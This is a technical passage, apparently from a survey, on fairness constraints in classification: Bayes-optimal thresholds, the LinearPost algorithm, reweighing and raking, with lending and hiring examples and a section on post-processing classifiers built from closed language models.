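r(x, y) is the probability that y is the wrong prediction, g(x, k) is the probability that the person belongs to group k, and w(y, k) is the penalty for assigning class y to a member of that group. Groups may overlap, and there may be more than two classes. Xian and Zhao compare groups with each other rather than with the population, so the multipliers that determine the weights sum to zero within each comparison, and the "− 1" in the formula for c(x) drops out.

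For two classes and a known group a, predicting 1 costs 1 − η + w(1, a) and predicting 0 costs η + w(0, a). The classifier should therefore predict 1 when

η > (1 + w(1, a) − w(0, a))/2.

Xian and Zhao's printed formula for this threshold swaps the two weights. If approving a member of the group adds 0.1 to the loss and refusing one adds nothing, the threshold should rise to 0.55, but the printed formula lowers it to 0.45. Using that formula would widen the gap instead of closing it. Their algorithm directly compares the losses from approving and refusing, so the error does not affect it.

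### Criteria that depend on the label

Under equal opportunity, approving someone who will probably default hardly changes a group's true positive rate, and the correction has to reflect that. Let p be the share of the population with a positive label, and q_g the group's share of those people. Adding λ_g times each group's gap in true positive rates makes the cost of predicting 1 equal to 1 − 2η(x) + η(x) × e(x), where

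e(x) = (1/p) × Σ_g λ_g × (1[x in g]/q_g − 1).

The threshold becomes 1/(2 − e(x)), provided e(x) is below 2. Suppose half of all applicants would repay, and that women and over-60s make up the same shares of repayers as of applicants. With the same two multipliers, e is twice the c in the table. The threshold is then 1/2.24 = 0.446 for older women and 1/1.88 = 0.532 for younger men. The adjustments still add up within e, but they no longer add directly to the threshold.

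For each group, an attribute-blind lender needs the probability that an applicant with given features belongs to the group and would repay. The lender can predict this directly, or multiply the probability that the applicant belongs to the group by the probability that a group member with the same features would repay.

Equalized odds needs a second set of multipliers, for the gaps in false positive rates. Their total, d(x), is multiplied by 1 − η(x), because only people with a negative label count towards those rates. The cost of predicting 1 is then

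1 − 2η(x) + η(x) × e(x) + (1 − η(x)) × d(x),

which gives a threshold of (1 + d)/(2 + d − e) as long as the denominator is positive. Xian and Zhao's printed threshold for equalized odds has its weights reversed in the same way as the one for demographic parity.

### Ratios, unequal costs and accuracy parity

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2026) extends the theory to ratio measures and to accuracy parity, which requires the same error rate in every group. Its main theorems are for intersectional groups. The extended version (2025) adds a corollary for single-attribute groups, where the corrections sum across attributes, as in the lending example.

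They also allow false positives and false negatives to have different costs. If a bad loan costs a lender 7 and a missed good loan costs it 3, the threshold before any fairness shift is 0.7 instead of 0.5. The four shifts in the table would give thresholds of 0.64, 0.69, 0.68 and 0.73.

A ratio measure might require each group's approval rate to be at least 80% of the population's, or P(Ŷ = 1 | g) − 0.8 × P(Ŷ = 1) ≥ 0. This constraint is still linear, so the same derivation works with 0.8 in place of the 1 in the formula for c(x). With the multipliers from the lending example, every threshold falls by a further 0.006. The average threshold no longer has to stay at 0.5, because approving more people in every group brings the ratio closer to 1 even if the absolute gap stays the same. Yang, Huang and Chang apply the same limit to the ratio of refusal rates, which raises thresholds when it binds.

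Under accuracy parity, by contrast, approving someone in a known group changes the group's expected number of errors in proportion to 1 − 2η(x), just as it changes the overall error. The penalty for predicting 1 is therefore (1 − 2η(x)) × (1 + c(x)). As long as 1 + c(x) is positive, the best threshold is 1/2 whatever the multipliers are. If false positives and false negatives are weighted equally, an attribute-aware lender that already uses this threshold cannot lower any group's error rate, so it can equalise the rates only by making extra mistakes in the groups it predicts best. The thresholds move if the two kinds of mistake are weighted differently.

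### Why some decisions have to be random

The threshold formula does not specify how to classify someone whose probability is exactly at the threshold. This almost never happens when probabilities are continuous, but it can matter a great deal when many people share the same features.

Suppose a lender has equal numbers of male and female applicants and knows only whether each has a good or poor credit record. People with a good record repay with probability 0.8, and people with a poor one with probability 0.3. Among the men, 70% have a good record, compared with 50% of the women. The most accurate rule approves everyone with a good record and rejects everyone else, and it is wrong for 24% of applicants.

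Without a lottery, the lender can achieve exact demographic parity only by approving everyone or no one, because a deterministic rule can approve 0%, 50% or 100% of women and 0%, 30%, 70% or 100% of men. Approving everyone is more accurate, with an error of 40%. With a lottery, the lender can approve all applicants with good records and 40% of the women with poor ones. Both approval rates are then 70%, and the error falls to 28%. The multiplier for women is −0.4, which puts their threshold at 0.3, so all the women with poor records fall exactly on it.

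Yang, Huang and Chang's main theorems allow a classifier to approve tied people with any probability. This is harmless when ties have probability zero, but in the lending example, only approving tied people with a probability of 40% gives parity. The 2022 paper by Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng gives the required probability explicitly for two groups, so its theorem does not need a continuity assumption.

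Equalized odds can require random decisions even if no two people have the same probability of repaying. Suppose the best common target is a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. A threshold achieves both rates for women, but the lender predicts men's repayment better, and every threshold for men that approves 80% of repayers approves fewer than 10% of defaulters. The lender can instead use a threshold that approves 90% of male repayers and 11.25% of male defaulters, and then refuse one in nine of the approved men at random. In the cost formula, this corresponds to e = 1 and d = −1 for men, which makes the cost of approval zero for every man. All men are therefore tied, and the mixture in the 2020 theorem covers such ties.

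Xian and Zhao break ties by adding a tiny amount of random noise to the estimated risks each time the classifier makes a decision. In the lottery example, the noise would spread the estimated risks of the women with poor records over a narrow band around 0.3, and the lender could set the threshold so that 40% of them fall above it. With two classes, the noise they use in their experiments adds at most about 0.01 percentage points to the error.

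Under a lottery, two women with identical records can get different answers, and Xian and Zhao acknowledge that people may find this unfair. They suggest accepting a looser tolerance to keep the classifier deterministic. The lender with two kinds of credit record would need a tolerance of at least 0.1, and at that level the original classifier passes without correction.

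## Estimating the adjustments from data

A real lender has to estimate each applicant's probability of repaying, their probability of belonging to each group, and the multipliers, all of which the optimal rule assumes are known. Xian and Zhao's LinearPost algorithm takes the probabilities from ordinary trained models and the multipliers from a linear programme, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns.

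### LinearPost step by step

For demographic parity with two possible decisions, the lender goes through these steps:

1. Train a model on labelled records to estimate η̂(x), the probability that an applicant with features x will repay. This is ordinary training, with no fairness constraint.
2. Train a group predictor ĝ(x, k), which estimates the probability that the applicant belongs to group k. A lender that has the attributes can skip this step and set ĝ to 1 for members and 0 for everyone else.
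3. Calibrate the group predictor on further labelled records, so that about 30% of the people with a predicted 30% chance of being over 60 really are over 60. Xian and Zhao make this step optional and recommend it to users who need a very small violation.
4. Take a fresh sample of applicants and solve a linear programme for the most accurate decisions within the tolerance.
5. Convert the programme's dual solution into one weight per group, and use the weights to decide on new applicants.

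The programme in step 4 has an unknown f_i for each of the N applicants in the sample, the probability of approving applicant i. The solver minimises

(1/N) × Σ_i f_i × (1 − 2η̂(x_i)),

which is the part of the predicted error that the decisions can change. For every group k it has to keep

|(1/N) × Σ_i f_i × ĝ(x_i, k)/π̂_k − q| ≤ α/2,

where π̂_k is the average of ĝ(x_i, k) over the sample. The sum is the group's predicted approval rate, and q is a reference rate that the solver also chooses. Two groups that are both within α/2 of q are within α of each other, so the lender needs one constraint per group instead of one per pair. For 1,024 cells, that means 1,024 constraints instead of 523,776.

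The sample needs no labels or recorded attributes, because the predictions are used in place of both. This suits a lender with many applications on file but few loans with known outcomes. The theory requires that the sample was not used to train the two models.

Solving the programme gives decisions only for the people in the sample. The rule for everyone else comes from the dual, a companion problem whose solution puts a price on each constraint. The price is the rate at which the error would fall if the lender loosened that group's limit slightly, and it is zero for groups strictly inside their limits. Dividing the price by the group's share π̂_k gives the weight w_k, which is negative for groups at the bottom of the permitted band and positive for groups at the top. The lender then approves a new applicant when

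η̂(x) > (1 + Σ_k ĝ(x, k) × w_k)/2.

The lender's four thresholds, which ranged from 0.44 for older women to 0.53 for younger men, come from dual variables of 0.02 for sex and 0.016 for age. These differ from the multipliers used earlier because LinearPost compares groups with each other, not with the population. Women are half of applicants, so their weight is −0.02/0.5 = −0.04, and men's is +0.04. Over-60s are a fifth of applicants, so their weight is −0.016/0.2 = −0.08, and younger people's is 0.016/0.8 = +0.02. An older woman's threshold is therefore (1 − 0.04 − 0.08)/2 = 0.44.

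The threshold rule and the programme's solution can differ only for people who fall exactly on a threshold. There is usually at most one such person per group, so the difference is negligible in a large sample.

### Overlapping groups and intersections

Overlapping groups change only the group predictor, ĝ. It must be a multilabel model instead of an ordinary classifier, because each person's group probabilities no longer have to add up to 1. For example, the same applicant can have a 90% chance of being a woman and a 50% chance of being over 60. The lender can also train a separate yes-or-no model for each group. The linear programme keeps the same form, with a reference rate for each attribute.

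Intersections fit the same framework, but every cell needs its own predicted probability, constraint and weight, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of attributes. In their Adult experiments, Xian and Zhao use 17,095 people to solve the programme. With that many people, ten binary attributes and an attribute-blind predictor, constraints on the 20 single-attribute groups would involve about 340,000 coefficients, constraints on the 1,024 cells 17.5 million, and constraints on all 59,049 gerrymandering groups about a billion. The lender can constrain only the cells instead of all the gerrymandering groups, because equal rates across the cells guarantee equal rates across every larger group.

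Xian and Zhao suggest replacing the solver with an iterative method like that of Kearns and colleagues, which treats the problem as a game between a classifier and an auditor. They leave this to future work. The iterative method would reduce computation, but the lender would still have to estimate how likely each applicant is to belong to cells that contain very few people.

### What happens when the predictors are wrong

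Errors in the label predictor reduce accuracy. Xian and Zhao prove that the resulting increase in error rate is at most the average absolute error in the predicted risks, summed over the classes. With two classes, if η̂ is off by 0.03 on average, the classifier's error rate is at most 6 percentage points higher than that of the best fair classifier. These errors don't affect demographic parity, because η̂ does not appear in its constraints. They do affect equal opportunity, because the group predictor then has to estimate who would repay.

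Errors in the group predictor can affect both fairness and accuracy. The harm to fairness depends on whether the predictor is right on average among people whom the rule treats alike. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and the same predicted 60% chance of being a woman, but the true chance is 20% for half of them and 100% for the rest. If 60 of the 100 are women, the programme's estimate of women's approval rate is still correct, because the rule makes the same decision for all 100.

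Xian and Zhao turn this into a bound. Let S be a set of people who share the same risk estimates and the same list of group probabilities. Write P(S | k) for the share of group k that falls in S, and P̂(S | k) for the predictor's estimate of that share. The classifier's violation is then at most

α + max_k Σ_S |P̂(S | k) − P(S | k)|.

The second term is the group predictor's multicalibration error. If this error is zero, the classifier meets the tolerance exactly, even if the predictor is poor at telling individuals apart.

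This condition is hard to meet when groups overlap. The people in S share every group probability, so the estimated probability of being a woman must be accurate among applicants who also have the same estimated probabilities of being over 60, of being Black, and so on. With ten attributes, few people share all ten estimates. Calibrating each group's probabilities separately does not guarantee that the condition holds.

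The danger to accuracy is greatest when the tolerance is small. Xian and Zhao show this with a constructed example, which can be restated in terms of lending. Half the applicants are women, and 52.5% of women and 47.5% of men have a good credit record. Everyone with a good record repays, and everyone else defaults. Approving everyone with a good record and no one else makes no mistakes and produces a gap of 0.05 in approval rates, which a tolerance of 0.05 allows.

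Now suppose the group predictor overstates the link between sex and credit record, giving people with good records a 55% chance of being women when the true figure is 52.5%. The estimated gap is then 0.10, so the programme halves the difference in treatment between good and poor records, for example by approving half the people with poor ones. This makes a quarter of all decisions wrong, even though the true gap was already within the lender's limit.

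In general, if the predictor overstates the gap by ε and the perfect rule only just meets the tolerance, the error rises from zero to ½ × ε/(α + ε). With ε = 0.05, the error rises as follows.

| Tolerance α | True gap of the perfect rule | Gap according to the predictor | Error after post-processing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 42% |

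Xian and Zhao's upper bound for this kind of loss is four times as large and has the same shape. It gives a second reason, besides the inherent conflict between accuracy and parity, why accuracy often drops steeply as users tighten the tolerance.

### How much data the weights need

Even with perfect predictors, the lender estimates the weights from a sample. For two classes and K groups, Xian and Zhao prove that with probability 1 − δ this adds to the violation an amount of the order of

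(1/P(g)) × √((K + ln(K/δ))/N),

where g is the smallest group. A group half as common doubles the bound, and the lender needs four times as many applicants to bring it back down.

The bound is much worse for cells than for single attributes. Suppose a lender records ten binary attributes, each held by half the applicants. Every single-attribute group is half the population, but the smallest cell is at most 1/1,024 of it. The smaller cells and the larger number of groups together make the bound more than 3,000 times as large. In practice the error probably grows less than this, since the standard error of a group's rate grows only with the square root of 1/P(g). Even so, the increase is a reason not to fit a weight for every cell.

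The extra classification error has a similar term, divided by α, so small groups and a small tolerance both increase a lender's error.

### LinearPost in experiments

Xian and Zhao tested LinearPost on four datasets, one of them in two versions, without giving the classifier the protected attribute. The table shows how long the linear programme took to solve at a tolerance of 0.001.

| Dataset | Prediction | Attribute | People in the sample | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
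| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Race (2 groups) | 1,847 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Adult | Income over $50,000 | Sex | 17,095 | 0.6 s | 0.8 s |
| ACSIncome | Income over $50,000 | Sex | 116,515 | 5 s | 6 s |
| ACSIncome | Five income bands | Race (5 groups) | 116,515 | 16–18 s | 77–88 s |
| BiasBios | 28 occupations | Sex | 55,080 | 39 s | 47 min |

ACSIncome is a larger and more recent census dataset built to extend Adult, and BiasBios contains short biographies. Every experiment uses one attribute, so none tests overlapping groups. The run times still give an idea of how long computation would take with overlapping groups. Equalized odds on BiasBios needs 3,136 constraints, more than the 2,048 that demographic parity would need for the 1,024 cells formed by ten binary attributes, with an upper and a lower limit for each cell. Computing time is therefore unlikely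 to be the main obstacle at ten attributes, but estimating the cell probabilities may well be.

Xian and Zhao compared LinearPost with two other post-processing methods. The first, by Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), uses a similar form of rule but finds the weights by grid search, trying combinations on labelled data and keeping those that work. Search time grows exponentially with the number of constraints, so Xian and Zhao capped the search at 5,000 combinations.

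The second method, FairProjection, comes from *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* (Alghamdi et al., 2022). It replaces the original scores with the closest set of scores that satisfies the fairness constraints. In these experiments, "closest" meant the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The adjustment multiplies each person's odds by a factor that depends on their group probabilities. The lender gets adjusted scores instead of decisions, which is useful if someone else will act on them. However, staying close to the original scores does not necessarily minimize wrong decisions, and equal average scores do not guarantee equal approval rates once the lender applies a threshold.

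Of the three methods, LinearPost usually gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and its advantage was clearest with more than two classes. Grid search sometimes achieved smaller fairness violations but took much longer to run. FairProjection ran out of memory on equalized odds with more than two classes.

Xian and Zhao also tried two methods that act during training: reductions and adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict group membership from the first model's internal features. These could reach higher accuracy than post-processing, which is limited to the original model's scores, but in most cases they could not reduce the violation as far. Xian and Zhao attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation. Reductions trains many classifiers and may stop before it has converged, and adversarial training is unstable because its two models are trained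 towards opposite objectives, whereas the linear programme can be solved exactly. Reductions also took the longest to run.

LinearPost did not always keep violations within the tolerance it was set. As Xian and Zhao lowered the tolerance towards zero, the gaps on new data could stop shrinking while accuracy kept falling. They attribute this to overfitted weights and to errors in the group predictor. Calibration often lowered violations or improved accuracy, but not for every dataset, model and criterion. They used off-the-shelf calibration methods and calibrated on the same sample they used for the linear programme so that every algorithm had the same data, though they say a separate sample would be better. Giving the classifier the attribute usually improved accuracy and, in most cases, made smaller violations possible.

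In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) ran LinearPost as a baseline for their own method, giving the classifier the attribute and setting a tolerance of 0.05. On COMPAS, LinearPost cut the gap in positive predictions between Black and white defendants from 0.28 to 0.06, and accuracy fell from 68% to 67%. On ACSIncome with five racial groups, the largest gap fell from 0.25 to 0.06 and accuracy from 79% to 78%.

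Equalized odds was harder to achieve on COMPAS, the smaller dataset. The gap in true positive rates fell from 0.27 to 0.09 on COMPAS, still well above the tolerance, and from 0.24 to 0.06 on ACSIncome. COMPAS has only about 1,850 people for fitting the weights and as many for testing, so part of its remaining gap is probably noise.

### Flipping decisions and choosing error rates

Some organisations have a model's yes-or-no decisions but not its scores. Hardt and colleagues showed how to equalise error rates in this case by changing some decisions at random, and Morina and colleagues extended the method to intersectional groups. Each intersectional group has one probability of approval for people the model approved and another for people it refused. Linear programming can find all of these probabilities, even when fairness is measured by a ratio, because limits on the ratio can also be written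 as linear constraints.

With ten binary attributes, there are 2,048 probabilities to estimate, and the organisation has to know everyone's attributes. The method also discards information when scores are available. To lower a cell's approval rate from 60% to 50%, the lender refuses one in six approved applicants at random, including some who are almost certain to repay, whereas raising the threshold would refuse the sixth with the lowest scores.

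Jiang and Dobriban combine thresholds with random changes. They start from each group's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. Their method has two stages:

1. Trace the curve for each group on labelled data, and use a linear programme to choose one point per group, on or below the curve, so that the total error is as small as possible and every fairness constraint holds.
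2. Build a classifier that reaches those points. If a point is on the curve, a threshold or a lottery between two thresholds is enough. If it is below the curve, change some decisions at random, as few as possible.

The unknowns in this programme describe points on curves instead of people, so it stays small however large the sample is. It can also enforce predictive parity, which LinearPost cannot. Predictive parity compares groups by the share of their approved applicants who repay, so the decisions appear in the denominator and the constraint is not linear. Jiang and Dobriban make it linear by fixing a target share that all groups should be close to, and they repeat the calculation for a range of targets. If no solution exists, they multiply all the tolerances by the smallest factor that makes one possible.

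They tested the method with a limit of 0.05 on each of four gaps at once. The average results over 50 runs on ACSIncome with five racial groups were as follows.

| | Unadjusted | LinearPost, demographic parity only | Direct intervention, all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Gap in positive predictions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
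| Gap in false positive rates | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Gap in predictive parity | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

Enforcing demographic parity alone widened the gap in predictive parity from 0.23 to 0.35. Closing all four gaps lowered accuracy by ten percentage points. A comparison method that chose its points using the test labels also reached only 69%, so most of the loss comes from the constraints and the underlying model rather than from the choice of points. Jiang and Dobriban count a limit as met if the average gap is within two standard deviations of it, which is why 0.07 passes. This rule is easier to meet for methods whose results vary a lot between runs.

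Gaps that a user leaves unconstrained can grow much larger. In another experiment, Jiang and Dobriban limited the gaps in true positive rates, in predictive parity and in the false omission rate (the share of refused people whose true label is positive) to 0.10 each. The method came close to all three limits. But accuracy fell from 78% to 57%, the gap in positive predictions doubled from 0.24 to 0.48, and the gap in false positive rates rose from 0.09 to 0.57.

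Jiang and Dobriban describe their method as supporting multiple protected attributes, but they test this with one attribute, race, in five categories. To handle several attributes, a user would treat each combination of attribute values, or cell, as a group. The programme would grow in proportion to the number of cells, and the classifier could be built separately for each cell, so computing time is manageable. Getting enough data is a more serious problem, because each cell needs its own ROC curve estimated from labelled records. In a cell with five people who would repay, the estimated true positive rate can take only six values.

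### Moving whole score distributions

The weights that LinearPost finds are valid only for the threshold the lender planned to use. If the lender approves fewer people because of a recession, raising every threshold by the same amount can bring the disparities back. Xian and Zhao say the lender would then have to repeat the post-processing.

Methods based on optimal transport avoid this by giving every group the same distribution of scores. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men. A woman who scores higher than 70% of women has a score of 0.50, and a man who scores higher than 70% of men has 0.60. Both receive the average, 0.55. Once scores are averaged this way at every rank, any threshold approves equal shares of women and men. The usual form of the method minimizes the squared change in scores, which, as with FairProjection, is not the same as minimizing the number of wrong decisions.

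Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2024), in *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, extend this to several attributes by adjusting for one after another, for example first for sex and then for age. Each step ranks people only within the groups of one attribute, which avoids the small samples that come with cells. But like single-attribute methods, it can miss disparities between cells. In the fairness gerrymandering example, adjusting for sex and then for race would change nothing, because the rates by sex and by race are already equal.

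### Searching for the multipliers directly

Yang, Huang and Chang propose a post-processing algorithm for intersectional groups and, unlike Xian and Zhao, test it with two attributes at once. They estimate the probabilities of a positive label and of each combination of cell and label, and put both into the formula for the optimal rule. They then try multipliers between −1 and 1 for every cell and record each classifier's accuracy and fairness violation.

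Each combination of multipliers is quick to try because it only changes thresholds, but the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. With 21 values per multiplier, the four cells formed by two binary attributes give 194,481 combinations. A third binary attribute raises this to about 38 billion. Yang, Huang and Chang mention two alternatives that scale better: solving a dual problem, as LinearPost does, or adjusting the multipliers step by step according to the measured trade-off.

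They ran the algorithm on Adult and COMPAS, first with sex or race as the only protected attribute and then with both. Their methods achieved better trade-offs than LinearPost, reductions, and Chen and colleagues' grid search in most cases, especially when the classifier could not use the attributes. A version applied during training often did better still, particularly on COMPAS.

It is hard to say how much of the advantage over LinearPost comes from the algorithm. Both methods use essentially the same rule for demographic parity, so with identical predictors they can differ only in their multipliers. LinearPost sets these from predicted group membership, while a grid search can set them from disparities measured on labelled data. This protects the grid search against errors in the group predictor, as long as the search is small enough to run. Results for two attributes on two datasets don't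 show what happens when the search is too large.

### Classifiers built on closed language models

Language models can classify cases they were not specially trained for. For example, a user can describe a loan applicant and ask whether the applicant will repay. If the model is closed, meaning its developers keep the weights private, the user cannot retrain it or inspect its internal representations. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, show that post-processing still works, because it needs only probabilities, which the user can get by prompting the model.

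For the Adult dataset, the model receives a description of a person as a list of plain phrases and answers a multiple-choice question about the person's income. It then answers two questions about the person's sex, one supposing that the income is above $50,000 and the other that it is not. The probabilities that the model assigns to the answer letters give a rough estimate of how likely each combination of sex and income is. A logistic regression on labelled examples corrects these estimates, and the corrected estimates are the input to LinearPost or another fairness algorithm.

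How a user gets the model's probabilities depends on what the provider reveals. In Xian and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely words or word fragments at each position. BiasBios has 28 occupations, so some were missing, and Xian and colleagues gave those a probability close to zero. If a provider reveals no probabilities, the user can ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state its confidence.

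They also tested three open models, Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Gemma 3, which let them compare prompting with training classifiers on the models' internal representations. On Adult, with fewer than 1,000 labelled examples, classifiers using the four probabilities from the prompts did better than those using either the 97 original features or the thousands of numbers in Llama's internal representation. With more data, they stopped improving and the other two overtook them, so prompting is most useful when labels are scarce. More capable models also tended to give better results, so the much stronger models released since GPT-4o may do better.

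One of Xian and colleagues' five datasets, CivilComments, has overlapping groups. It consists of online comments, and the task is to detect toxic ones. The groups are comments that mention Christianity, Judaism, Islam, Hinduism or Buddhism, and a comment can mention several. The aim is equal false positive rates, so that a harmless comment is no more likely to be flagged because of the religions it mentions. They apply this criterion to all 31 combinations of one or more religions.

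Each comment is given six prompts, one about toxicity and one about each of five religions, and the answers are multiplied as if they were independent. A logistic regression trained on 20,000 comments then corrects the result. It has to distinguish 64 outcomes, because each of the 32 possible sets of religions can occur with a toxic or a harmless comment. The number of outcomes doubles with each added group and would reach 2,048 with ten. LinearPost avoids this exponential growth when it handles overlapping groups, but preparing its inputs this way does not.

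Because some combinations are rare, Xian and colleagues measure the violation as a weighted sum:

Σ_I P(I, harmless) × |FPR(I) − average FPR|,

where I is a combination of religions and P(I, harmless) is the share of all comments that mention those religions and are harmless. The most accurate classifier built from the language models' answers or internal representations had a violation of just 0.007, before any method had to reduce it further.

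Like any size-weighted measure, this one gives little information about small groups. The experiment therefore compares methods over a narrow range of violations, from 0.007 to zero, in which common combinations have the most influence.

Across the five datasets, the fairness algorithms generally achieved better trade-offs than mixing the unadjusted classifier with one that gives everyone the same answer. Xian and colleagues also tested whether the questions about group membership were necessary by repeating the experiments with only the answers about the label. This made the results worse in nearly all cases on Adult and ACSIncome. On COMPAS, BiasBios and CivilComments, it sometimes did no harm and sometimes helped slightly.

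They found an explanation for two of these datasets. On COMPAS, the language models' answers predicted race poorly. A classifier trained on them had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy in each group) of only 66%, where guessing would give 50%. On BiasBios, the predicted occupations alone revealed a person's sex with a balanced accuracy of 88%, so asking about it directly added less. They give no such analysis for CivilComments, so it is unclear whether eliciting group probabilities helps when the groups overlap.

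## Setting training weights once, before training

An organisation that trains its own model can give each training example a fixed weight, based on the person's group and label, and then train as usual. Most learning algorithms minimise the total error over the training examples, so an example with a weight of 3 counts as much as three copies of it. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, set out the formula for these weights that later work treats as standard.

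### Making group and label independent

An example with group s and label c gets the weight

w(s, c) = P(s) × P(c)/P(s, c),

where P(s, c) is the share of training examples with that group and label. The numerator is what this share would be if group and label were independent. Combinations that are rarer than independence implies get a weight above 1, and commoner ones get a weight below 1. In the weighted data every group has the same share of positive labels, while the size of each group and the overall share of positives stay as they were.

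Suppose an employer trains a model on 400 past applicants, 100 in each of four cells. It hired 30% of them overall, but only 10 of the 100 older women. If hiring were independent of cell, it would have hired 30 of them, so each of the 10 gets a weight of 30/10 = 3.0. Each of the 90 older women it rejected gets a weight of 70/90 ≈ 0.78.

| | Hired | Weight if hired | Weight if rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
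| Young men | 50% | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Older men | 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Young women | 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Older women | 10% | 3.00 | 0.78 |

Some learning algorithms do not accept weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and drop others until each combination of group and label has as many records as it would if group and label were independent. They choose the records either at random or, in what they call preferential sampling, by taking those closest to the decision boundary.

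They tested these methods with one binary attribute at a time. A decision tree trained on Adult gave men positive predictions 16.5 percentage points more often than women. Preferential sampling cut this gap to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%. The weights also kept accuracy high, but gave a somewhat worse overall trade-off between accuracy and the gap.

### One attribute, every cell, or one attribute after another

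Kamiran and Calders left combinations of attributes to future work, and gave the example of data that disadvantage Black women but favour white women. If the employer computes weights from sex alone, hired women get a weight of 1.5 and hired men 0.75, and both sexes end up with a weighted hiring rate of 30%. But the rate is still 39% for young men and 16% for older women, and the gap between young and older applicants grows slightly, from 20 percentage points to 22.

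Trained models show similar side effects. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested 11 fairness methods, including these weights, on five datasets with two protected attributes each. On average across the methods, improving fairness for one attribute reduced it for the other in 57.5% of cases.

The employer could weight by cell, as in the table above, or correct for one attribute at a time. After correcting for sex, it multiplies the weights by factors that equalise the rates by age. This changes the rates by sex to 31% for men and 29% for women, so it corrects for sex again, and alternates until the rates are equal both by sex and by age. Survey statisticians call this raking, and use it to match a sample to known population totals.

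| Weighted hiring rate | No weights | By sex | By raking | By cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young men | 50% | 39% | 27% | 30% |
| Older men | 30% | 22% | 32% | 30% |
| Young women | 30% | 42% | 32% | 30% |
| Older women | 10% | 16% | 27% | 30% |

In this example, raking removes most of the disparity between cells without using any cell's own hiring rate as a target. With ten binary attributes, raking fits 40 factors, one for each combination of single-attribute group and label, while weighting by cell requires 2,048 weights. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for survey weighting, recommends raking to avoid overfitting small cells but advises against it for conclusions about subgroups. Raking would change nothing in the fairness gerrymandering example because the rates by sex and by race are already equal there.

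Raking also needs categories, so the user must first divide a continuous attribute such as age into bands, as *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) notes. *balance* warns that the order of the attributes can leave some undercorrected. Loukas and Chung (2023), in *Demographic Parity*, point out that the order does not affect the final result as long as it stays the same throughout, so undercorrection is mainly a risk when the user stops raking too soon.

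### Small and empty cells

The sampling noise that makes small cells hard to measure also affects their weights. Suppose a cell contains 25 people, and the employer's underlying hiring rate is 10% for that cell and 30% overall. If the sample includes five hires from the cell, each gets a weight of 1.5. If it includes only one, that person gets a weight of 7.5, which is 30% of the cell's total, and the model may learn that person's peculiarities.

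A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². This is the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise average. For the cell with one hire, it is about 9 instead of 25. The loss is mild in the employer's original data, where the effective sample size is about 348 for 400 applicants.

About 7% of cells like this one would contain no hires. The formula then divides by zero, and no weighting of rejected applicants can produce a positive example. Loukas and Chung avoid this by adding a small count to both labels for every combination of attributes and features that occurs in the data. Their algorithm then scales these counts up until the cell has its required share of positives. Anything the model learns about successful applicants from that cell is therefore extrapolated. Loukas and Chung leave out unobserved combinations because extrapolating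 too far could mislead.

Another option is to correct only partway. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) analyses a related problem, in which two groups' shares of the training data differ from their shares of the population where the model will be used. For linear regression, full correction minimises the bias and equal weights minimise the variance, so with limited data the best weights lie in between. If the employer set its weights halfway between 1 and their full values, the weighted hiring rate for older women would be 20%.

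### Why independent labels do not guarantee fair predictions

Kamiran and Calders say only that a model trained on the weighted data is "likely" to make less discriminatory predictions. If a model takes each applicant's cell as an input and estimates probabilities perfectly, weighting the data has the same effect as setting a threshold for each cell. The weights multiply the odds of a positive label by w(s, 1)/w(s, 0), which for older women is 3.0/0.78 = 3.86. Recommending everyone above 50% on the weighted data is therefore equivalent to using a threshold on the original probability of 21% for older women, 70% for young men, and 50% for the other two cells.

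LinearPost chooses thresholds to make predicted approval rates more equal. The thresholds implied by the weights depend only on how many people in each cell have each label, so they may not equalise the rates. If the features predict exactly whom the employer hired, every probability is 0 or 1, so any threshold between them gives the same decisions and the model reproduces the original rates of 50%, 30%, 30% and 10%. If the features add no information beyond the cell, everyone's weighted probability is 30% and the model recommends nobody. A very flexible model can also fit every training label exactly whatever the weights are, in which case the weights have no effect.

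The weights also change the mix of people in the training data, but not the mix the model will later be applied to. Loukas and Chung address this by imposing three conditions on the adjusted data: cell and label must be independent, the other features must keep their original relationship to the label, and each cell must keep its original mix of features. They use the same cycle of corrections as raking to find the distribution closest to the real one that meets all three conditions.

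Each cell keeps its real features, so a model that sees the protected attributes and learns the adjusted distribution perfectly will give every cell the same average score in the real population. The share of positive decisions may still differ between cells. A model that doesn't see the protected attributes gains nothing, because it learns the original relationship between features and label. Loukas and Chung generated synthetic census records from the adjusted distribution, with six cells defined by sex and race, and report no remaining bias in random forests trained on those records.

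### More missed cases in a minority

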